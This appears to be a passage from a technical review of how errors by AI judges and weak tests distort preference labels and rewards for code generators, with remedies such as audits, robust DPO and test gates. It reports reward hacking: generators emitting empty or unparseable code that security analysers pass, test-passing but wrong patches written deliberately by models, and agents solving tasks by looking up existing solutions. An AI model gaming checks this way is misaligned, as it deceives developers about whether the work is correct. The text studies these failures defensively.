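The model was small and is now old, and simple tests may miss different faults than an AI judge does. Still, the result suggests caution about the error rates in benchmarks for judges, because nobody optimised the benchmark programs to get high ratings from the judge. The same judge may do much worse on programs from a generator trained against a reward model that has learned the judge's weaknesses.

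### Code that is safe because it does nothing

Security rewards have a particularly obvious weakness, because a program that does nothing has no vulnerabilities. A static analyser may also report no problems in text that isn't valid code.

*Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding* (2025) describes code generators trained on about 10,000 pairs of insecure and secure programs written by GPT-4o. The two programs in a pair are often nearly identical, so its method, localized preference optimization, applies the preference only to the tokens that differ. When models were trained with this preference alone, they tended to produce incoherent code or code that could not be parsed, which analysers can treat as secure.

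This stage of training did not use the analysers, so the generator had not learned to fool them. The training did not encourage it to keep the rest of the program intact. The project fixed this by also training the generator to imitate the remaining tokens of the secure program. The table shows the results for StarCoder2, a model with 7 billion parameters.

| Model | Programs with a security issue | Programming tasks solved at first attempt |
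|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.3% | 33.2% |
| Trained with the imitation term | 11.4% | 38.9% |
| Trained without the imitation term | 8.0% | 27.4% |

A developer who looked only at security would choose the last model, which solves fewer tasks than the original. (The security measure counts only valid programs, so unparseable output can't be the whole explanation for the 8.0 per cent.)

Wu, Du and colleagues (2026) planned for this problem in *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*. In their method, SecCoderX, a reward model checks each program for a particular type of weakness. A program judged secure earns 2 points. They point out that an empty program would always count as safe, so they also compare each program with the one the original model wrote for the same task.

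A program earns 1 point if its length is between 30 per cent shorter and 50 per cent longer than the original. It loses half a point if it is 30 to 50 per cent shorter, and 2 points if it is more than 50 per cent shorter or longer. Another term is the product of the security points, the length points, and 1 plus the structural similarity of the two programs (from 0 to 1). Correct formatting adds 1 point. The totals below follow from these rules.

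| Program | Format and security only | Full reward |
|---|---|---|
| The original program, with its vulnerability | 1 | 2 |
| An empty program | 3 | −3 |
| A repaired program with 90% structural similarity | 3 | 7.8 |

With the simpler reward, an empty program scores as well as a proper repair. The full reward gives it the lowest score of the three. But the extra terms measure resemblance, not whether the program works. A repair that reverses one comparison in the code would keep almost the same length and structure, and could still score almost as high as possible.

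The guard worked fairly well. The next table shows results for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, averaged over two security benchmarks. SafeCoder and ProSec are earlier training methods for secure code.

| Training | Secure programs | Functionality | Secure and functional |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.6% | 57.3% | 32.5% |
| SafeCoder | 43.7% | 40.4% | 20.2% |
| ProSec | 48.3% | 37.2% | 20.5% |
| SecCoderX | 54.0% | 56.3% | 35.8% |

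Half of the functionality results came from a judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the rest came from unit tests. SecCoderX improved functionality from 54.3 to 56.5 per cent according to the judge's ratings, but functionality fell from 60.2 to 56.1 per cent on the tests. On HumanEval+, which also uses tests but is unrelated to security, the model improved from 79.9 to 82.7 per cent, so its general ability did not decline.

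Wu and colleagues also removed parts of the reward one at a time. Removing the length term raised functionality by 0.8 points and lowered security by 5.7. The generator evidently did not start producing empty programs, perhaps because the other terms still discouraged them.

SecCoderX also shows that an unreliable reward can be useful. Averaged over four tests, its reward model caught 81 per cent of vulnerable programs, but only 59 per cent of the programs it flagged were vulnerable. Training against it still made the generator's code more secure. Many of the reward model's errors may have been close to random, or may have involved features the generator could not easily exploit.

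### A generator that improved on AI labels

In *CodeUltraFeedback*, Weyssow, Kamanda and colleagues (2024) report a clear success with labels from a weak judge. They took 10,000 programming instructions and collected four answers to each from a pool of 14 models. GPT-3.5 rated the answers from 1 to 5 on one of five properties, such as readability, efficiency or style. The team then trained CodeLlama-7B-Instruct with supervised fine-tuning, followed by DPO with high-rated answers as preferred and low-rated answers as rejected.

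Although none of the five properties was correctness, the trained model solved more problems on HumanEval+. Its pass@1, the chance that a single program passes the tests, rose by 10.5 per cent relative to the original model. Its pass@10, the chance that at least one of ten programs passes, rose by 26.6 per cent. (These are relative gains. A relative gain of 10 per cent would take a pass rate of 30 per cent to 33.)

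This result is evidence against the idea that imperfect AI labels generally ruin a generator, but we can learn little from it about how many of the labels were faulty. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 wrote some of the answers and received the highest average ratings, 3.98 and 3.69, compared with 3.39 for the next best model. The labels could favour these stronger models without being accurate about readability. A small model that learns to write more like GPT-4 will probably write more correct programs, even if many individual ratings are wrong.

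The generator also shows signs of having learned preferences specific to GPT-3.5, which supplied the labels. With GPT-3.5 as the judge, the trained model beat every larger open model in the comparison, including CodeLlama-34B and WizardCoder-33B. With GPT-4 as the judge, the gains were smaller, although the model still beat the two larger CodeLlama models. GPT-3.5 might simply be a more lenient judge, but one would expect it to show a larger gain if the generator had partly learned to produce the kind of code it prefers.

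GPT-3.5 tended to rate well-commented code higher. In an example about readability, it gave an answer by GPT-4 the top rating and praised its comments. It rated another answer 2, calling the code clear but the comments minimal. Its instructions asked it to assess comments, and a preference for them is harmless if the code works.

### Has anyone varied only the errors?

No published study seems to vary only a judge's errors on code and then measure the resulting generator. Such an experiment would keep the programs, the starting generator and the training method the same. One version would reverse a chosen share of the labels at random, another would reverse labels only on pairs with a certain cue, and both would test the programs that each trained generator writes.

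The closest evidence comes from *Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding*, which compared StarCoder2 models trained on different versions of a dataset of paired programs. Analysers found security issues in 37.4 per cent of the programs that GPT-4o had written as the secure half of a pair. After GPT-4o revised these programs once using the analysers' reports, 12.7 per cent still had issues.

| Training data | "Secure" programs with an issue | Generator's programs with an issue | Tasks solved at first attempt |
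|---|---|---|---|
| No revision | 37.4% | 30.7% | 36.1% |
| One revision | 12.7% | 11.4% | 38.9% |
| One revision, flawed examples removed | 0% | 11.7% | 37.9% |
| Three revisions | 9.4% | 12.2% | 36.5% |

The generator trained on unrevised data wrote insecure programs almost three times as often as the one trained on data revised once. But the revision changed the programs as well as the number of flaws, so the generator also had better code to imitate. The same two analysers guided the revisions and measured the results, which may exaggerate the improvement.

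A label can be correct even if the preferred program has a flaw, because the rejected program may be worse. That could be why removing the last 12.7 per cent had almost no effect on security. Three rounds of revision did not help either. They removed a few more flaws but tended to produce overcomplicated code, and the generator trained on it solved fewer tasks.

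## Which checks find or reduce faulty labels?

Running both programs is the most reliable check on a correctness label if the tests are good. Several easier checks each remove one cause of error, and an audit shows how many errors remain. No check catches every error, and one correction designed for random errors makes systematic errors worse.

### Preparing the question

Stating the criterion in the prompt takes almost no effort and makes the judge less likely to choose on other grounds. In *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution*, two small models made far more mistakes on security when the prompt left out the criterion. But a judge told to compare correctness can still misread the program.

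A criterion can also be too short. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) gave several AI judges the same written criteria for essays, dialogues and other text. On six of the seven sets with graded scales, all the main judges gave lower average marks than the human raters. Rao and Callison-Burch suspect that the raters followed conventions that the written criteria left out, but they did not test this. For code, the missing detail might be the input size in an efficiency comparison, or which inputs an attacker controls in a security comparison.

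A team can check for position bias by showing the judge each pair in both orders. In CodeJudgeBench, this bias changed some judges' accuracy by up to 14 points. The team keeps a label if the judge chooses the same program both times and records a tie otherwise. Suppose a judge chooses by position in 20 per cent of pairs, and reads the code in the rest but gets 15 per cent of those wrong. If the team asks once, 22 per cent of the labels are faulty. If it asks twice, the pairs the judge chose by position become ties, and 15 per cent of the remaining labels are faulty.

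The second question doubles the number of judge calls and doesn't reduce the 15 per cent, because a judge can misread a program in either position. Putting every labelled pair into the training data in both orders, as Liu and colleagues did, doesn't correct a label that the judge chose because of position.

Removing comments takes out claims such as "correct code", which made every judge in the study by Moon and colleagues more lenient towards wrong programs. In Python, a team can do this by parsing each program and printing it again with the standard `ast` module. This removes ordinary comments but keeps docstrings, the descriptions at the top of functions, because Python treats them as part of the program. False claims in docstrings would remain, as would misleading variable names and unused functions. Comments should stay in when the criterion is readability.

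### Running the code

When both programs run, tests can replace the judge's opinion on correctness, and measured running time or instruction counts can replace its opinion on efficiency. Static analysis can partly replace its opinion on security, although a clean scan is weak evidence that code is secure.

Masud and colleagues recommend execution as the main reward for writing, translating and repairing code that tests can check. For code completion, they suggest comparing the output with reference code. One method in their survey builds preference pairs from reference code, so no judge has to choose the better code.

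A wrong program can still pass its tests, however. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, measured how often this happens. He had language models try to write patches for 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified that would pass a task's tests without solving its problem. He then ran the successful patches alongside the reference fix.

| Attacker | Tasks that accepted a patch with different behaviour | Tasks where it differed on an input from the task description |
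|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, without seeing the reference fix | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The last column is safer to rely on, because a patch can differ from the reference fix on some unmentioned input and still be a valid solution. The last row is closest to reinforcement learning, where the generator doesn't see the reference fix.

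These figures come from deliberate attacks, so they show what a generator could find rather than what usually happens. For ordinary output, Rajan examined 873 patches from the data used to train SWE-agent-LM-32B, a model that repairs code. All had passed their tests, and none was identical to the reference fix. On a case mentioned in the task description, 19.4 per cent of the patches behaved differently from the reference. A language model judged 6.9 per cent to be wrong fixes, and a second model's review gives a range of 6.4 to 10.5 per cent. No person checked these verdicts.

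Tests can also reject correct programs, which is worse for a preference pair because it can reverse the label. Rajan cites an OpenAI audit of 138 difficult SWE-bench Verified tasks, which found that the tests for at least 59.4 per cent of them reject some correct solutions.

Asking a language model for more tests solves neither problem unless someone runs the new tests on a known correct program. When Rajan did this, 65 of 105 tests failed on the reference fix, so they would have marked a correct answer wrong. He also had a judge read tests and predict whether each one would catch a particular wrong patch. He could check 61 of its positive predictions by running the code, and 31 were right.

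Keeping only tests that pass on the reference fix and fail on the wrong patch worked much better. Rajan obtained 290 such tests for 324 wrong fixes that his wider search found in the same training data. This method needs a reference fix, which most new programming tasks don't have.

A judge may be more useful for finding bad tasks than for rejecting bad programs. In the Qwen Team's *The Verification Horizon* (2026), an AI agent explores each task's files and tests, then decides whether the instruction is clear and whether the tests match it. The team scored the agent's answers against human annotations using F1, a score out of 100 that falls with false alarms and missed cases. The basic version scored 94 on clarity but only 75 on whether the tests match the instruction.

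Filtering out the tasks this agent considered poor led to a better code generator on two SWE-bench variants and about the same result on SWE-bench Verified. Some attempts also passed good tests by cheating, for example by looking up an existing solution. With the filter and a monitor that watched how the generator worked, the share of tasks it solved by cheating fell from 28.6 to 0.6 per cent, and the share it solved legitimately rose from 40.2 to 60.5 per cent.

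It's less certain how much ordinary weak tests harm a generator. Rajan makes no claim about this and cites one experiment on short MBPP tasks, in which weak tests made a difference of only 0.20 points on new problems. Those tasks are much simpler than repairs to a large repository, where a generator has more ways to pass without solving the problem.

### Stronger judges and more judges

If the code cannot run, a thinking model is probably the best replacement for a weak judge, given the results on CodeJudgeBench. It can still miss well-hidden faults and those that depend on code outside the prompt.

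Another common method is to take a majority vote among several judges. This works well when their mistakes are unrelated. If three judges each err independently 20 per cent of the time, the majority is wrong 10.4 per cent of the time.

Voting helps much less when a misleading cue affects all the judges. The table below gives the percentage of pairs on which the majority is wrong in the earlier example, where each judge errs on 60 per cent of pairs with the cue and 10 per cent of the rest, or 20 per cent overall. It assumes that the judges' errors are independent apart from the cue's effect.

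| Number of judges | Unrelated mistakes | Shared cue, all pairs | Shared cue, pairs with the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 60.0 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 15.2 | 64.8 |
| 5 | 5.8 | 14.3 | 68.3 |
| Very many | 0.0 | 20.0 | 100.0 |

As votes are added, the majority makes fewer errors on ordinary pairs and more on pairs with the cue, until it is wrong only on the pairs with the cue, and on all of them. The overall error rate is then back at 20 per cent.

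Keeping only unanimous labels has a similar weakness. With three judges, the team would keep 64 per cent of the pairs, and only 6.9 per cent of those labels would be faulty. But nearly all the faulty labels would be on pairs with the cue, where 77 per cent of the kept labels would be wrong. A reward model would learn the cue more strongly from this set than from one judge's labels, even though the set looks cleaner.

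Rao and Callison-Burch found that AI judges share many mistakes. They compared three language models, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, with Jev, a different kind of model that returns only probabilities for a fixed set of answers. They took Jev's 12 most confident errors on each of the seven sets with graded scales, 84 in all, and looked at the language models' answers to the same questions. Of the 252 answers, 242 (96.0 per cent) repeated Jev's wrong answer, compared with an expected 50.3 per cent if the errors were unrelated.

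More expensive judging hardly changed this. The language models repeated 97.2 per cent of these errors at high reasoning effort, and their higher-priced versions repeated 94.8 per cent. No jury was significantly more accurate than its best single judge.

The study covers chemistry answers, health advice, learners' essays, dialogue and general assistant replies, but no code. Many of the supposed errors are also debatable. On the six graded sets with several raters per item, the raters had disagreed with each other on 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors. It is much clearer whether a program sorts a list correctly, so the figure of 96 per cent may not apply to code.

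Code shows signs of the same problem, though. In the study by Jain and colleagues, a majority vote of 14 judges missed most of the bad programming feedback. Weak judges also did worse than guessing on CodeJudgeBench pairs that had misled stronger judges.

Giving the judge more information may help more than adding votes. In *The Verification Horizon*, increasing one model's votes from three to five raised its score for matching tests to instructions from 75.0 to 78.4. Keeping three votes but adding worked examples and the reference fix raised the score from 75.0 to 81.2. The percentages are consistent with a benchmark that has only 47 positive cases for this question, so these differences amount to only a few tasks.

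A team can still save money with several judges by having a cheap one label everything and sending only its uncertain cases to an expensive one. When Rao and Callison-Burch simulated this with Jev as the cheap judge, the combination matched the best language model for less than half the cost on seven of their nine sets. It gained at most 2.7 points over the best single judge, even when they chose the uncertainty threshold with hindsight. The cheap judge's most confident errors never reach the expensive judge, which would probably repeat them.

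### Auditing a sample

An audit estimates how many faulty labels remain. Suppose a team draws 200 labels at random, runs a sound oracle on each pair and finds that 30 contradict it. The estimated error rate is 15 per cent. The usual 95 per cent margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.15 × 0.85 / 200), or about 5 points, so the true rate is probably between 10 and 20 per cent. A training set of 50,000 labels would then contain 5,000 to 10,000 faulty ones.

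The margin depends on the sample size and hardly at all on the size of the training set. To halve it, the team would have to check 800 labels. The team should count ties separately from faulty labels.

The overall rate is not enough to decide what to do. The same 30 errors could be distributed like this:

| Pairs | Labels checked | Faulty labels | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the cue | 160 | 8 | 5%, give or take 3 |
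| With the cue on the worse program | 40 | 22 | 55%, give or take 15 |
| All | 200 | 30 | 15%, give or take 5 |

A reward model could average out errors that were spread evenly, but here it would probably learn to prefer the worse program whenever that program has the cue. With only 40 such pairs, the team cannot be sure that the judge is wrong more than half the time. The team should draw more pairs with the cue and weight the results by how common those pairs are in the full training set.

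Splitting the results by criterion matters just as much. On CodePrefBench, Mistral Large 2 chose the worse program in 0.5 per cent of the security pairs, 18.5 per cent of the efficiency pairs and about 34 per cent of the correctness pairs. A training set with equal numbers of each kind of pair would have an average error rate of about 18 per cent. Someone relying on that average might discard good security labels and trust the correctness labels too much.

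Errors in the oracle also distort the estimate. If the oracle is wrong on 5 per cent of pairs and the judge on 11 per cent, and their errors are unrelated, the judge will appear to be wrong on about 15 per cent. The team should therefore have someone review the pairs where the two disagree before counting them all as the judge's errors.

Where no automatic oracle exists, people must audit the labels, which is expensive. Liu and colleagues estimate that three developers at California's minimum wage would cost about $6.10 per pair. The dollar amounts for the models in this table follow from their relative costs.

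| Who labels | Cost per pair | Cost of 50,000 pairs | Score on correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers | $6.10 | $305,000 | 84.9 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | about 6 cents | about $3,000 | 68.9 |
| Llama-3-70B | about 0.2 cents | about $90 | 55.7 |
| CodeFavor classifier (12B) | about 0.005 cents | about $3 | 58.0 |

The developers took an average of 6.8 minutes each for a correctness pair and about 9 minutes for an efficiency or security pair. Having three developers check 200 pairs would take about 78 hours in total and cost $1,220 at the minimum wage. That is affordable for an audit, but labelling a whole training set this way would cost a hundred times as much as using the largest model.

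Human audits work best for correctness. The developers saw no difference in most of the security pairs, so a security audit needs specialists. People may also miss the same errors a judge misses, as they did with zero in the digit-counting programs.

### Correcting for a known error rate

Once a team has an estimated error rate, it can try to correct for it during training instead of checking every label. Robust DPO does this for random errors. It combines the ordinary DPO loss for the recorded label with the loss for the reversed label, where *e* is the error rate:

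```
robust loss = ((1 - e) × loss(recorded) - e × loss(reversed)) / (1 - 2e)
```

If every label has the same probability *e* of being wrong, the average of this loss equals the ordinary loss on perfect labels. The method requires the overall error rate in advance, as *RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out. An audit can supply that rate.

When *e* is 0.2, the recorded label gets a weight of 0.8/0.6, or 1.33, and the reversed label gets −0.2/0.6, or −0.33. If 80 per cent of the labels are right, the errors cancel out, because the total weight on the right order is 0.8 × 1.33 − 0.2 × 0.33, which is exactly 1.

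The formula fails for the cue example, where the overall error rate is also 20 per cent but only 40 per cent of the labels on pairs with the cue are right. On those pairs, the weight on the right order is 0.4 × 1.33 − 0.6 × 0.33, or one third, so the correction reduces the effective share of right labels from 40 to 33 per cent. The formula is based on most labels being right, so it strengthens the majority even on these pairs, where the majority is wrong.

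In the earlier calculation with β at 0.1, uncorrected labels raised the generator's share of wrong programs from 5 to 75 per cent. With the corrected loss, the share rose to 98 per cent.

The correction also goes too far on the pairs without the cue, where 90 per cent of the labels are right. It gives the right order a weight of 1.17 and the wrong order a weight of −0.17, so the loss no longer has a minimum and keeps falling as the generator's preference becomes more extreme. In practice, training would stop at some point.

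A separate error rate for each group would fix both problems. With *e* at 0.6 for the pairs with the cue, the formula gives the right order a weight of 1 again. But the team can only do this if its audit has identified the cue, and in that case it's simpler to discard those pairs or label them with an oracle, neither of which depends on an exact estimate. The formula also becomes useless when *e* is close to 0.5, because it divides by a number near zero.

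### Correcting labels one at a time

Newer methods try to work out which individual labels are wrong. Cao and colleagues estimate the probability *w* that a label is right from two numbers. One is *p*, the probability that the model in training gives to the recorded preference. The other is *η*, the estimated reliability of whoever supplied the label:

```
w = p × η / (p × η + (1 - p) × (1 - η))
```

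Suppose a judge has a reliability of 0.8 and the model gives its label a probability of 0.1. Then *w* is 0.08/0.26, or about 0.31. Training gives the recorded label a weight of 0.31 and the reversed label a weight of 0.69. It then sets the judge's reliability to the average *w* of that judge's labels, and repeats the process.

Cao and colleagues' method can separate a careful labeller from a careless one if the model is already good at telling which answer is better. They prove that it finds each labeller's true reliability, but the proof assumes that the model's probabilities are perfectly accurate. This assumption fails if the model has learned the judge's cue. If the reliability stays fixed at 0.8 in the cue example, repeated rounds lead to the same result as robust DPO, with a weight of one third on the right order.

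*PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) also allows for ties. It measures how strongly the model being trained favours the chosen answer over the rejected one, subtracts the same measure for the frozen starting model, and compares the result with those for recent pairs. A high value suggests that the label is right, a very low one suggests that it is reversed, and a value near the average is weak evidence either way. The method gives a weight to each possibility (right, reversed or tied), and training follows the label, reverses it or discourages a strong preference in proportion to those weights.

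Allowing ties could help with code, because many ordinary pairs contain two correct or two incorrect programs. When Cho and colleagues replaced 30 per cent of their training pairs with ties, their method's advantage over ordinary DPO grew from 8.3 to 18.5 points.

They also reversed some labels at random. The table shows how often a reward model rated the answers from a small trained model above those from a model trained with ordinary DPO on the original labels.

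| Method | 5% reversed | 10% reversed | 20% reversed | 30% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLC-DPO | 66.9 | 65.6 | 71.3 | 61.9 |
| RE-PO | 46.9 | 48.1 | 40.6 | 38.8 |
| Method listed as rDPO | 49.4 | 46.9 | 35.0 | 26.9 |

PLC-DPO looks far better, but its developers ran the test themselves, on one small set of general questions without code. Cao and colleagues report that RE-PO improved on ordinary methods by up to 7 points in their own tests. The last row may not concern the formula above, because Cho and colleagues credit the method they call rDPO to different people than Cao and colleagues do.

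Random reversals are easier to handle than systematic errors. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence may be misleading when the model in training and its frozen starting version share systematic errors, which is quite likely when both models and the judge learned from similar data. If all of them favour code with a reassuring comment, the method will classify a faulty label as right and may reverse a correct one. A team that suspects this problem needs evidence from outside the models, such as a test result.

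### Tests as a gate

The simplest way to combine test results with a judge's score is to average them, but then a high score from the judge can make up for a failed test. Suppose ten tests cover the digit-counting task, one of them uses zero, and the judge again prefers the program that fails on zero. The judge's scores below are invented.

| Program | Tests passed | Judge's score | Average | With tests as a gate |
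|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, which handles zero | 10 of 10 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| B, which fails on zero | 9 of 10 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0 |

Averaging the judge's score with the test results can reward an incorrect program more than a correct one. With a gate, a program must pass every test before the judge's score counts, so the score affects only the ranking of programs that passed. Masud and colleagues describe one such method, Posterior-GRPO, which adds a reward for good reasoning only after the code has succeeded. They recommend reserving learned preferences for secondary goals and making them depend on correctness where possible.

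The same rule works for preference labels. If one program passes and the other fails, the tests supply the label. If both pass, the judge can compare them on readability or another secondary criterion. If both fail, the team can discard the pair. The judge is therefore never used to label correctness, the criterion on which judges in CodePrefBench did worst.

In reinforcement learning, gating can leave the generator with nothing to learn from on a hard task, because all its attempts may fail and get zero. A softer rule gives failed attempts partial scores but keeps them below every attempt that passed. The combined reward that worked best for Shum and colleagues used such a rule, though they did not compare it with a plain average. On the hardest tasks, the softer rule lets the judge's errors affect the reward again, because only the judge's score distinguishes the failed attempts.

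A gate is also only as reliable as its tests. If they reject a correct program, the judge's score cannot reverse that, so the team should first run the tests on a known correct solution. If they accept a wrong program, the judge may still rank it first. Where a reference fix exists, the team can look for such programs by comparing each program's behaviour with that of the fix on further inputs, as Rajan did with his training data. An AI review can then separate real faults from harmless differences. Rajan gave his AI reviewer the actual outputs and let it accept patches that had behaved differently from the reference fix, but did not let it reject any that had behaved the same.
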